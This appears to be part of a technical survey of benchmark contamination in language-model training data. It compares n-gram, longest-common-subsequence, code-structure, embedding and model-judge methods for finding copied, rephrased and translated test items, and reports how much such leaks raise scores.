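The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes the procedure as a 13-gram match plus an LCS ratio above 0.6. It presents the second condition as a way to reduce false negatives, particularly for common mathematical expressions. But requiring both conditions can only make the filter flag fewer samples, so the second condition instead reduces false positives, such as a long solution that shares one standard formula with a test item.

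The baker copy with "sold" meets both conditions, because six of its 13-grams match and the LCS ratio is 0.97. If a copy has "packs" instead of "fills" and "still" instead of "left", the ratio is 0.94, but no 13-gram matches, so the filter keeps the copy. The formula in the Qwen2 report would catch it if the team applied the formula alone, since a 13-word subsequence can have gaps, but the team would then have to compute an LCS for every pair.

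The filter does catch variants that keep most of the wording. The Qwen2.5-Math team found and removed many problems in MATH's training set that closely resembled test problems. One was to find the remainder when 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + ⋯ + 9 + 10 is divided by 8, and in the matching test problem the divisor is 9. With symbols removed, the two problems share a run of 14 words and numbers, and their LCS ratio is 14/15. The changed number comes at the end, where it breaks the fewest n-grams.

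When the Qwen2 team checked whether leaks had affected its scores, it dropped the LCS condition and set aside every test item with a 13-gram match. Scores stayed about the same. But both versions of the check require a 13-gram match, so edited copies without one could remain in the training data, and the test items they came from could be counted as clean.

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a way to relax the first stage. A 13-gram match flags a document unless the 13-gram is on a list of common phrases. If there is no such match, the program counts the 7-grams that the document shares with each test item and divides by the number of 7-grams in the shorter text, so a long page doesn't lower the score. The copy with "packs" and "still" shares 11 of 25 7-grams, or 0.44, and the copy with changes at words 8, 16 and 24 shares 4, or 0.16. A threshold low enough to flag either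 copy would also flag more unrelated text.

Tu and colleagues consider combinations of n-grams and LCS promising but not suitable for every case.

### How Olmo 3's tool scores a match

Decon, the tool behind several of the searches described earlier, tolerates gaps while it collects evidence and then computes a weighted form of containment. *Olmo 3* documents the steps that follow the first matching n-gram in a training document:

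1. The program retrieves every test item that contains the n-gram.
2. It moves left and right through the document and looks up further n-grams. An item drops out after 11 misses, and the search ends when no items remain.
3. For each item, it adds up the weights of the distinct question n-grams it found and divides by the total weight of the question's n-grams. An n-gram weighs more if fewer test items contain it.
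4. It combines this with the scores of an answer and passage found near the question.

For items with a question and an answer, the question counts for 75 percent of the score and the answer for 25. If the item also has a passage, the question counts for 70 percent, the answer for 20 and the passage for 10. A match on the passage alone therefore can't get an item flagged, which avoids the false alarms that GPT-3's rule produced on reading benchmarks. If the question has fewer than 20 distinct n-grams, some of its weight moves to the other parts.

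Short texts are supposed to need a stronger match, but the published formula would make long texts harder to flag. It multiplies the overlap by 1 for texts of up to 20 tokens and by a factor that falls to 0.8 at 50 tokens. The factor makes more sense as the minimum overlap needed to flag a text.

With 8-grams, one changed word causes eight misses in a row. The search continues past them, but the score can still fall below the threshold. If each word of the baker item is one token and all n-grams weigh the same, the copy with "sold" has an overlap of 16/24 = 0.67. If the document also has the answer, the score is 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.75. The K2-Horizon team's threshold was 0.85, so it would have kept the document. Without an answer, a question needs at least 61 tokens to reach 0.85 after a change near the middle. With the tool's default 5-grams, the baker copy scores 0.81 without the answer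 and 0.86 with it, before any penalty for short texts.

The Olmo 3 team also ran a check that doesn't depend on matching text. It trained the base model by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Such training has raised the benchmark scores of some other models, possibly because it brings out solutions they had memorised. Olmo 3's scores stayed flat or fell. This is evidence against heavy leakage, but a few edited copies of test items might not have produced a visible gain.

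### Matching programs by their structure

A programmer can rename every variable without changing what a program does, so text similarity is a poor guide to whether two programs are the same. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) therefore compared structure as well as text in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*. They searched for the reference solutions to MBPP and HumanEval in the GitHub section of The Pile and the Python section of the Stack, a collection of openly licensed code.

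For each solution, Riddell and colleagues moved a window of the solution's length through the code one character at a time and computed a Levenshtein similarity from 0 to 100. They kept the 500 best matches and used Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses, to compare them with the solution. Dolos parses a program into a syntax tree, which records its structure, such as a condition inside a loop, but not its layout or variable names. It then counts the k-grams that two trees share. The final score is the higher of the two similarities. They could not run every comparison, because they estimated that searching only the Stack's Python files for MBPP would take 520,000 CPU hours, or 59 years on one processor core.

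The text and structure measures each found copies that the other missed. One MBPP solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. The Stack has a function with the same structure that does this for a graph, and it scores 79 on text and 93 on structure. Another solution appears in the Stack almost word for word, but inside comments, which the syntax tree leaves out, so it scores 91 on text and 0 on structure.

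| Benchmark | Corpus | Solutions with a score of 100 | Solutions with a score above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | The Pile | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| MBPP | The Stack | 20.8% | 50.8% |
| HumanEval | The Pile | 12.2% | 29.9% |
| HumanEval | The Stack | 18.9% | 63.4% |

The Stack's developers had already removed text that matched the two benchmarks, so these are matches that a string search missed. Some are false positives. For example, a function that counts the non-negative numbers in a list scores 100 against one that counts the non-positive numbers. Other solutions are so simple that many programmers would write them independently, such as one that just returns N − 1. But Riddell and colleagues searched for only one correct solution per problem and only in parts of each corpus, so they describe their counts as minimums.

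The test scores suggest that many of the matches affect performance. StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on the Stack, solved 71 percent of the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match there and 34 percent of the rest. The matched problems were not simply easier, since CodeGen-NL, a model of similar size trained on The Pile, solved 11.5 percent of them and 19.6 percent of MBPP as a whole. The studies of n-gram scores lacked this comparison between corpora. It is less informative for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems matched in The Pile also had a match in the Stack.

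The 50.8 and 63.4 percent figures are shares of the benchmark problems, but *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) cites them as shares of the code in the Stack. The paper checks its own training data with Levenshtein similarity alone and calls it almost free of contamination. That check can miss copies with renamed variables, such as the graph function that scored 79.

### Recall on noisy copies

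Measuring recall requires a collection in which all the copies are known. Silcock and colleagues used American newspapers, which reprinted news agency stories within a short time of each other. Annotators read every front-page article from 973 newspapers on four days in 1930, 1955 and 1974, and grouped the articles that came from the same original. The copies differ because editors cut and changed them and optical character recognition misread the scans.

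In the test set, 19 percent of the duplicate pairs shared no 10-gram and 31 percent shared no 15-gram. A search that needs one shared 10-gram can therefore find at most 81 percent of these pairs, and a 15-gram search at most 69 percent. The limit for 13-grams is between the two. The pairs' Jaccard similarity with 3-grams averaged 0.30, so a cut-off of 0.8 would miss most of them.

Silcock and colleagues compared four methods by how closely each reproduced the annotators' groups. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. False matches and misses both lower the score.

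| Method | Both years | 1930 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of all pairs | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Hashing | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| Neural model that turns each article into a vector | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| The same, with a second model that compares likely pairs | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

The gap is widest for 1930, where the scans are worse. The set measures here use 3-grams, which gave the best results. With 15-grams, the score for Jaccard similarity falls from 75.0 to 60.9. Automatic spelling correction raises the Jaccard score to 81.1, so better normalisation could remove some of the noise that lowers it. The neural models do better because they were trained on labelled reprints; a standard model for judging similarity of meaning scored only 70.0.

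The researchers also searched for test data in RealNews, a collection of about 13 million online news articles. ReCoRD, a reading benchmark, takes its passages from news. Hashing with 10-grams and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 found 2 of ReCoRD's 7,132 distinct texts in RealNews, while the neural model found 519. In a sample of the neural model's matches, 3 percent were false. Most of the matches were presumably source passages, which don't necessarily reveal the answers, but GPT-3 did substantially better on items with a near-duplicate.

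These figures don't transfer directly to benchmark questions. Scans of newspapers from 1930 contain far more errors than most web pages, which makes them harder to match. But a news article also contains many more n-grams that could be free of errors than a 31-word question does.

### Close wording and the same problem

*SoftMatcha 2* reports a more recent test on benchmark questions. Its soft search looks for strings of similar meaning and lowers a match's score for each inserted or deleted word, with a smaller penalty for words like "the". The researchers marked an item as contaminated if at least 80 percent of its 10-token strings had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. An exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 items from seven benchmarks. The soft search found 36 more, which the researchers read and classed as 18 copies with small changes, 11 versions of the same problem with different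 numbers and 7 false positives. Precision on these 36 is 81 percent if the items with different numbers count as leaks and 50 percent if they don't.

An exact search might also find some of the 18 additions. Only 55 percent of the ten-word strings in the edited baker item match exactly, so an exact search with an 80 percent rule would miss it, but a search for any shared 13-gram would find it. There may also be more altered copies than the small number of additions suggests, because the soft search works one word at a time and can't match pairs such as "U.S." and "United States".

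Loosening the threshold doesn't solve this. A page with the baker problem's numbers and every sentence rewritten has the same answer but may differ in most of its words. Any edit-distance threshold loose enough to accept that page will also accept one where the only change is from 7 to 5.

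## Rephrased and translated test items

A rephrased item keeps the meaning of a test item but changes its wording or language. Here is the baker problem in other words:

> Each box at a bakery holds 12 rolls. The owner filled 9 boxes on Monday, and customers bought 7. What is the total number of rolls in the unsold boxes?

The answer is still 24 rolls, but the two versions never share more than two words in a row, as in "12 rolls" or "on Monday". The share of matching 8-grams is therefore 0. A page about gardening also scores 0, so any threshold low enough to flag the rephrased problem would flag the gardening page too. An 8-word skip-gram search that allows four skips in each text also finds no match. The longest common subsequence is 12 words, or 40 percent of the shorter text, which is below both limits in Alibaba's filter for its Qwen models. A French translation would keep little more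 than the numbers 12, 9 and 7, and would lose those too if the translator spelled them out.

### Training on rephrased items

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how rephrased test items in training data affect a model's score. A strong language model such as GPT-4 rewrote each test item, and a detector such as an n-gram search compared the result with the original. If the two still matched, the model tried again, up to a set number of attempts. For MMLU, the instructions were to change the word order, use similar words and repeat no more than five consecutive words from the original. For HumanEval, the model also renamed variables, changed the type of loop and wrote new examples. In one GSM8K problem, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The longest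 run of words that the two full problems share is four words.

The researchers then trained models on the rephrased test sets and tested them on the originals. For MMLU, they trained for 16 epochs, or 16 passes through the whole rephrased set.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on rephrased items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 82.0% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
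| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Every model scored 100 percent after training on the unaltered test items, so training on the rephrased items produced 52 to 93 percent of the gain from a verbatim leak. On HumanEval, both CodeLlama models trained on rephrased items scored higher than GPT-4's 67.0 percent. On MMLU and GSM8K, the original models had five worked examples in the prompt and the trained models had none, so the comparison probably understates the gain.

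For a test of detection, Yang and colleagues took three MMLU subjects and made 200 pairs of questions for each. Half of the pairs consisted of a question and its rephrased version, and the other half were random. They scored each detection method by its F1,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that finds nothing. A 10-gram search had an F1 of 0 on every rephrased set: English rewordings and Chinese translations of the MMLU questions, and HumanEval solutions rewritten in Python or translated into C or JavaScript. Guessing would score 0.5.

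The method partly explains this result, since both the instructions and the loop aimed to eliminate long shared runs. A paraphrase written without trying to avoid detection may well keep ten words of the original. The experiment shows that a rewording can escape the search completely and still teach a model the answers, but it does not measure how often this happens by accident.

The 10-gram search also made mistakes on the unaltered questions. It scored 1 in sociology, 0.93 in algebra and 0.82 in US history. If it found all 100 exact copies, these scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about 16 random pairs in algebra and 45 in US history. Identical answer options caused some of these errors.

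### How large a dose

Training for sixteen passes on a reworded copy of an entire test set exposes a model to the test items far more than accidental leakage normally would. A page that paraphrases a few MMLU questions might appear once among trillions of tokens.

*LMD3* (2024), a study of how a model's accuracy depends on the amount of similar text in its training data, makes this objection to Yang and colleagues. It measures exposure in "effective epochs", counting each pass over a copy in proportion to the copy's similarity to the test question, so two passes over a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.8 effective epochs. In its experiments, paraphrases reliably raised accuracy on the leaked MMLU questions, and the gain was larger if the training data also included an exact copy. But the paper cautions that inflating scores as much as Yang and colleagues did may take many more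 effective epochs than expected. It concludes that suspected contamination alone is a poor reason to dismiss a model's results entirely, at least for models with about 7 billion parameters.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured the effect of adding exact copies of a mathematics test set to the data for the first and longest stage of training. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones, and with about 100 they reached the maximum score. Adding fresh training data weakened the effect because the copies then made up a smaller share of the data. A rephrased copy probably teaches a model less than an exact one, so it would take at least as many rephrased copies to have the same effect.

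The objection is weaker for later stages of training, which use much smaller datasets and often repeat them. Developers also generate synthetic training problems from existing ones, and this can produce many variants of the same test item. Spiesberger and colleagues found a statistically significant gain from fine-tuning on a realistic amount of reworded or equivalent tasks. Still, the jump from 54.8 to 85.9 percent is best read as showing how much rephrased items can raise a score when a model trains on them heavily. It would be a mistake to subtract a similar amount from the score of a model whose training data merely contains some rephrased items.

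### Translated items

A model can learn an answer in one language and use it in another. Yang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 80.9 percent on the English MMLU after training on a Chinese translation of the questions and options. When the researchers translated only the questions, the model scored 93.7 percent. The effect was smaller between programming languages. CodeLlama 13B's score on HumanEval, whose solutions are in Python, rose from 36.0 to 48.2 percent after training on solutions in C.

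In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3 8B to translate the multiple-choice test sets of MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MathQA (mathematics problems) into seven languages. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on one translated test set at a time, for 36 epochs, and tested the models in English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

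| Model and benchmark | Before | English | French | German | Italian | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MMLU | 64 | 98 | 79 | 65 | 80 | 81 | 71 | 66 | 68 |
| Llama 3, ARC-Challenge | 61 | 92 | 75 | 61 | 80 | 73 | 56 | 66 | 46 |
| Llama 3, MathQA | 42 | 98 | 95 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 87 | 84 | 82 |
| Qwen1.5, MMLU | 60 | 98 | 76 | 73 | 75 | 78 | 68 | 62 | 62 |
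| Qwen1.5, ARC-Challenge | 64 | 97 | 69 | 61 | 62 | 64 | 84 | 63 | 53 |
| Qwen1.5, MathQA | 39 | 96 | 90 | 89 | 88 | 89 | 80 | 77 | 77 |

Training on any of the translations raised the scores on MMLU and MathQA. The gain on MMLU ranged from 1.4 to 17.4 points, a wider range than the "5%-10%" in the paper's text. The gains on MathQA were much larger, perhaps because most of its answer options are numbers, which look the same in every language. On ARC-Challenge, five of the seven translations lowered Qwen1.5's score. Yao and colleagues suspect that the translations of this benchmark were poor.

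European languages usually helped more than Asian ones, possibly because they share more word fragments with English. But German added almost nothing to Llama 3's MMLU score, and Chinese gave Qwen1.5 its best result on ARC-Challenge.

Thirty-six epochs is an even larger dose than Yang and colleagues used. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, varied the dose. They fine-tuned four models on English training data plus Arabic translations of 0, 10, 50 or 100 percent of the test items. These are the scores on the English MMLU:

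| Model | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 |

The scores rise steadily, but the leak may not explain all of the increase. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the larger doses also meant more training overall. With 10 percent of the items leaked, Llama 3.2 gained 4.9 points. If the leak had helped only on the leaked items, it could have added at most 6.7 points, so this small model would have had to learn nearly three quarters of the leaked questions it had previously got wrong. Mistral, a much larger model, gained 0.3 points. Some of Llama's improvement probably came from the extra training. Gemma started below the 25 percent that guessing would give, so it may have learned little more than how to answer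 multiple-choice questions.

On XQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, two models improved at every dose, but Mistral's score fell from 30.2 to 11.4 when all the items were leaked. Each question comes with the passage that contains its answer, so having seen the question in training helps a model less.

If searching the training data fails, researchers can test the model itself. Yao and colleagues gave a model an MMLU question and measured how much of the text of the question's answer options it reproduced. Llama 3 reproduced 10 percent before training on the English test set and 73 percent after. When trained on translations instead, it reproduced less than 5 percent. The test measures recall of English text, and these models had memorised the answers in other languages.

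Yao and colleagues therefore replaced each wrong option with the correct answer to a different question, which should make the right choice easier to recognise. This raised Llama 3's MMLU score from 64 to 90 percent when the model had not been trained on the test set. The score of a version trained on Spanish translations of the test fell from 81 to 63 percent, presumably because it had learned several of the options as correct answers. The method doesn't require the training data, but it does require an uncontaminated model for comparison. Among released models, it flagged Microsoft's Phi-2 because its MMLU score barely changed. However, Phi-2 originally scored 24 percent, no better than guessing, so this is weak evidence of a leak.

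### Items that differ only in their numbers

Yang and colleagues found problems in GSM8K's test set that have the same structure as problems in its training set but different numbers. In one test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the matching training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both problems ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages, which is 50 in the test problem and 47 in the training problem.

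The two problems share at most eight consecutive words, "what is the sum of the ages of", so a 13-gram search misses the pair. An 8-gram search finds it, but by matching a phrase that could appear in any problem about ages.

Researchers disagree about whether such pairs are contamination. Yang and colleagues argue that a model trained on them may memorise the solution and generalise poorly to other kinds of problem, so its score would be a poor measure of its mathematical ability. *SoftMatcha 2* counts them as leaks. On the other hand, a benchmark's training set is meant for practice, and a student who solves Emil's problem after working through Diane's has learned something. Yang and colleagues leave the question open.

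The disagreement is partly about what the benchmark is meant to measure. Practice on Diane's problem is fair preparation if the aim is to find out whether a model can solve standard age problems, but not if the aim is to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Testing a model on the same items with new numbers would expose a memorised answer but not a memorised method, because the method would still work.

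Even new test items can resemble text that is already online. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions, searched the web for problems similar to those in the 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students. It found possible matches on the forum Mathematics Stack Exchange for six of the AIME problems, including one about five-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 5 once. A developer could train on these pages without having access to the competition's questions.

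### Embedding search and a model judge

To find rephrased items, a program has to compare meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure for two vectors a and b is

cosine similarity = a · b ÷ (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

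A developer who flags pairs by their similarity needs different cut-offs for different subjects. Yang and colleagues found that different questions on the same MMLU subject were much more similar in some subjects than in others. A cut-off of 0.8 works for abstract algebra but misses rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

A similarity cut-off also handles near-identical problems without anyone judging them. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), which describes a system that looks up solved problems while it reasons, excludes problems whose similarity to a test item is above 0.90. The filter removed a geometry problem that differed from a test problem only in asking for an exterior angle (similarity 0.956). *ThinkRetrieve* deliberately keeps problems with the same structure but a lower similarity, which the system can use as examples.

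Yang and colleagues use embeddings only to select candidates and leave the decision to a language model:

1. Compute an embedding for every test item and every training sample.
2. For each test item, find the k training samples with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Give each pair to a strong model such as GPT-4 and ask whether the training sample is a rephrased version of the test item.
4. Record the pairs for which the model answers yes.

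Comparing each of MMLU's 14,042 test questions with every sample in a training set of 184,000 would take 2.6 billion judgements. The first two steps reduce this to 14,042 when k = 1.

The table gives F1 scores for the rephrased MMLU questions. Both embedding methods use a cut-off of 0.5.

| Method | Algebra, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, English | Sociology, Chinese | US history, English | US history, Chinese |
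|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embeddings and model judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The judge is the only method that works in every column, although embeddings alone do slightly better in some. Multilingual embeddings found nearly all the Chinese history questions but hardly any of the English rewordings, which is odd because embeddings are supposed to compare meanings. On HumanEval, the judge scored at least 0.97 for all three programming languages, while the better of the two embedding models scored 0.94 for Python but only 0.77 for C.

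Yang and colleagues report that the judge raised no false alarms on MMLU, so all its errors were misses. Its F1 of 0.94 therefore corresponds to a recall of 89 percent. The test was easier than a real search in that its negative pairs were random, whereas a large corpus contains many problems that are similar to a test item without being the same.

With GPT-4 as the judge and k = 1, the method found these matches in real training data:

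| Training data | Benchmark | Items with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (sample) | HumanEval | 31 of 164 | 18.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama (sample) | HumanEval | 14 of 164 | 8.5% |
| MathInstruct | MATH | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% |
| MATH training set | MATH | 79 of 5,000 | 1.6% |
| FLAN, reasoning section | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 | 0.5% |

Yang and colleagues call all of these rephrased items, but some are copies. Their examples from MathInstruct repeat test problems word for word and add a request to write a program at the end. Their example from The Stack has the same task description as the HumanEval problem. An n-gram search could find these, so the totals overstate how many items such a search misses.

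Other examples are true rewordings. The MATH test set includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and the training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" Their longest shared run of words is "how many". The matches in CodeAlpaca are harder to interpret. An OpenAI model wrote this dataset, which includes a task to add up the numbers from 1 to n, as in a HumanEval problem. The model may have reproduced the test item or come up with a common beginner's exercise on its own.

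Finding leaked items by starting from each test item takes little compute, but with k = 1 the search returns only one training sample per item and leaves any others in place. *MegaScience* (2025), which describes a set of science questions for training models, starts from each training question instead. It retrieves the five most similar test items, uses Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether any of them is a paraphrase, and removes the training question if so. This checks every training question, but the number of judgements grows with the training data instead of the benchmark.

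### NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3.5

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, published in October 2026, documents a larger search of this kind. NVIDIA applied it to post-training data, the smaller datasets that turn a base language model into an assistant or agent, and checked them against 30 benchmarks. Each sample goes through four stages:

1. Normalisation. The program reduces the sample to its problem statement and strips text that recurs throughout its dataset.
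2. Candidate retrieval. The program compares the sample with every benchmark question in two ways. Verbatim overlap is the share of the question's 8-word and 13-word n-grams found in the sample. For semantic overlap, the program cuts both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes, computes an embedding for each and takes the highest cosine similarity between any two. It shortlists the strongest candidates for each question.
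3. Verification. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, examines each shortlisted pair with a verbatim overlap of at least 0.5 or a semantic overlap of at least 0.75.
4. Removal. The program deletes the sample if the judge finds severe contamination for any question.

The windows let the program find a short question inside a long sample, which would be difficult with one embedding for the whole text. The baker copy with "sold" for "sells" reaches the judge because 67 percent of its 8-grams match. The rephrased version at the start of this section has a verbatim overlap of 0, so it reaches the judge only if its semantic overlap is at least 0.75.

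The judge chooses one of six labels. Four count as contamination: direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage and method leakage. Answer leakage means that solving the training problem gives the answer to the test item, for instance as an intermediate step. Method leakage means that the same method solves both problems and only surface details or numbers differ. The other two labels are for texts that share only a topic or style, and for unrelated texts. The judge also rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4, and the pipeline removes samples that have a contamination label and a rating of 3 or 4. The pipeline could therefore keep or remove a problem like Diane's, depending on the judge's rating.

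To measure recall, NVIDIA created its own leaks by altering questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks involve working at a command line, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It used 13 kinds of change, most at four strengths, to produce over 10,000 altered items. A model other than the judge wrote the paraphrases and translations, so that the judge could not recognise its own style. NVIDIA added 12,763 unaltered questions from similar benchmarks as negatives.

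The judge identified 87.5 percent of the altered Terminal-Bench items and 79.1 percent of the altered GPQA items, with one false alarm. With cut-offs strict enough to avoid false alarms, verbatim overlap alone found 26.3 percent of the Terminal-Bench items and semantic overlap alone found 61.2 percent. The next table gives recall for each kind of change, averaged over the strengths of the change. An item counts as found if the judge or either overlap measure matched it to its source.

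| Change | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Capitals and small letters swapped | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Hidden among other questions | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nearby words reordered | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra white space | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Character noise | 88.5% | 84.8% |
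| Only the middle kept | 82.6% | 63.1% |
| Only the end kept | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Problem made more abstract | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Paraphrases, all of which the 10-gram search missed, are among the easier changes to detect here. Character noise, which alters letters or symbols, is harder to detect than paraphrasing, although a few typing errors would probably hinder a person less than a rewritten sentence. Detecting translations depends almost entirely on the judge. NVIDIA attributes the lower recall on GPQA to its short questions, which contain less distinctive text.

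Many of the misses come from the strongest changes, which could leave too little of a question to identify it. A training sample with most of the words missing might not help a model either, so NVIDIA describes the recall figures as conservative. The figures also depend on the mix of changes in the test. The pipeline will find a larger share of real leaks if most are exact copies, but it may miss about one in five if many are translations of short questions.

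In the real data, the pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 percent of the total. These samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0 percent of the benchmark questions. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accounts for 1,254 of the matched questions. The pipeline also matched a quarter of the problems in MATH-500 (a selection from MATH) and about 15 percent of the items in IFBench, which tests instruction following, and KernelBench, which tests low-level programming. It found no matches for eight benchmarks, mostly recent ones.

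The removed samples include MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese. Some ask for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. They share almost no n-grams with the test items. The removed samples also include Terminal-Bench tasks copied almost verbatim, but with different file paths and added setup instructions.

The 20,671 samples removed were 0.09 percent of the total, so the total was about 23 million. At the test's rate of one false alarm in 12,763, the judge would have removed about 1,800 clean samples, or 9 percent of the 20,671. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single false alarm. The true number is probably lower, because NVIDIA chose negatives that resembled the test items, and most training samples don't. Even losing 1,800 samples out of 23 million would do little harm.

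Misses matter more. A leaked sample stays in the data if it falls below both cut-offs or ranks too low among a question's candidates. The low ranking could happen if many copies of the same question are present. The pipeline also checks only problem statements, so it misses samples that give away a test item's answer in some other way.

Applying this method to the much larger corpora used earlier in training would take far more computation than an n-gram search. NVIDIA's embedding model has 0.6 billion parameters and performs about 1.2 billion operations per token, and because the windows overlap, it processes nearly every token twice. At four bytes per token, the 21.6 terabytes of K2-Horizon data would require about 1.3 × 10²² operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second would need about a year, compared with the 35 hours estimated earlier for an n-gram scan on one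 machine. A large developer could divide the work among a few hundred chips and finish in a day or two, not counting the judge's computation.

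## Semantic duplicates found in a real training corpus

A training text can give away a test item even if its writer never saw the benchmark. Suppose a school worksheet contains this question:

> A hall has 9 rows of 12 chairs. The caretaker takes away 7 rows. How many chairs remain?

The calculation and the answer, 24, are the same as in the baker problem. Spiesberger and colleagues would count a text like this as a semantic duplicate of the test item, and they call its presence in training data "soft contamination". They searched Olmo 3's training data for such texts, checked how many would be removed by published filters, and trained models on duplicates to see how much the models' scores rose.

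### The search

The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3's training data, so outsiders can search it. Spiesberger and colleagues took all the data used to turn the base model into the assistant Olmo 3 Instruct: 2 million prompts with responses, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. From the much larger corpus used to train the base model, they took a 1 percent sample that kept each source's share of the whole. The total was about 260 gigabytes, according to *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, an interim version of the paper (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026).

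They looked for duplicates of items from four benchmarks: 257 tasks from MBPP, 468 problems from the programming competition site CodeForces, 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles and 250 murder mysteries from MuSR. Like Yang and colleagues, they used embeddings to select candidates and a model to judge them, but on far more data. Computing the embeddings took two days on eight H100 chips. For each test item, they kept the 0.1 percent of training texts most similar to it and selected 100 of these from each dataset, either the most similar or a random sample. Gemini 3 Flash judged each text, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash accepted.

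For MuSR, the highest similarity was about 0.4, and the researchers found nothing like its murder mysteries when they read the closest texts. ZebraLogic had many exact copies, which they counted separately. They therefore ran the judge on the two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces. Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 percent of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The CodeForces figure could be higher, because the researchers searched only 1 percent of the base model's data.

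### How far to trust the judge

The judge used a broad definition of a semantic duplicate. For MBPP, it was told to accept a training task that is harder than the test item if solving the task would trivially solve the item too. For CodeForces, the final check was whether the training problem gives "significant algorithmic insight" needed for a major part of the test problem.

To measure the judge's errors, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled some pairs by hand and ran the judge ten times on each. Its verdicts were fairly consistent, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78 on CodeForces and 0.90 on MBPP, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. When the test item was a special case of the training problem, the judge wrongly rejected 30 percent of pairs on CodeForces and 16.5 percent on MBPP. When the training problem solved only part of the test problem, it wrongly accepted only 4 percent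 of pairs on CodeForces. The researchers conclude that their prevalence figures are too low.

That conclusion is less secure for the share of items with at least one duplicate, because each item has at least 100 chances to produce a false alarm. On MBPP, the judge labeled 4.5 percent of unrelated pairs as duplicates. At that rate, 99 percent of items would appear to have a duplicate among 100 unrelated texts. The second model should catch some of these errors, and the rate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 pairs. More importantly, the single most similar text was a duplicate for 90 percent of MBPP tasks, which a false-alarm rate of a few percent can't explain.

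The CodeForces result depends more on the weaker candidates. Only 28 percent of the problems have a duplicate if the search stops at the most similar text. The judge accepted none of the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, but an error rate of 1 percent could easily go unnoticed in so few pairs, and it would give 63 percent of items a false duplicate among 100 texts. It seems safe to say that a quarter of the CodeForces problems have a duplicate in the data searched, while three quarters is plausible but less certain.

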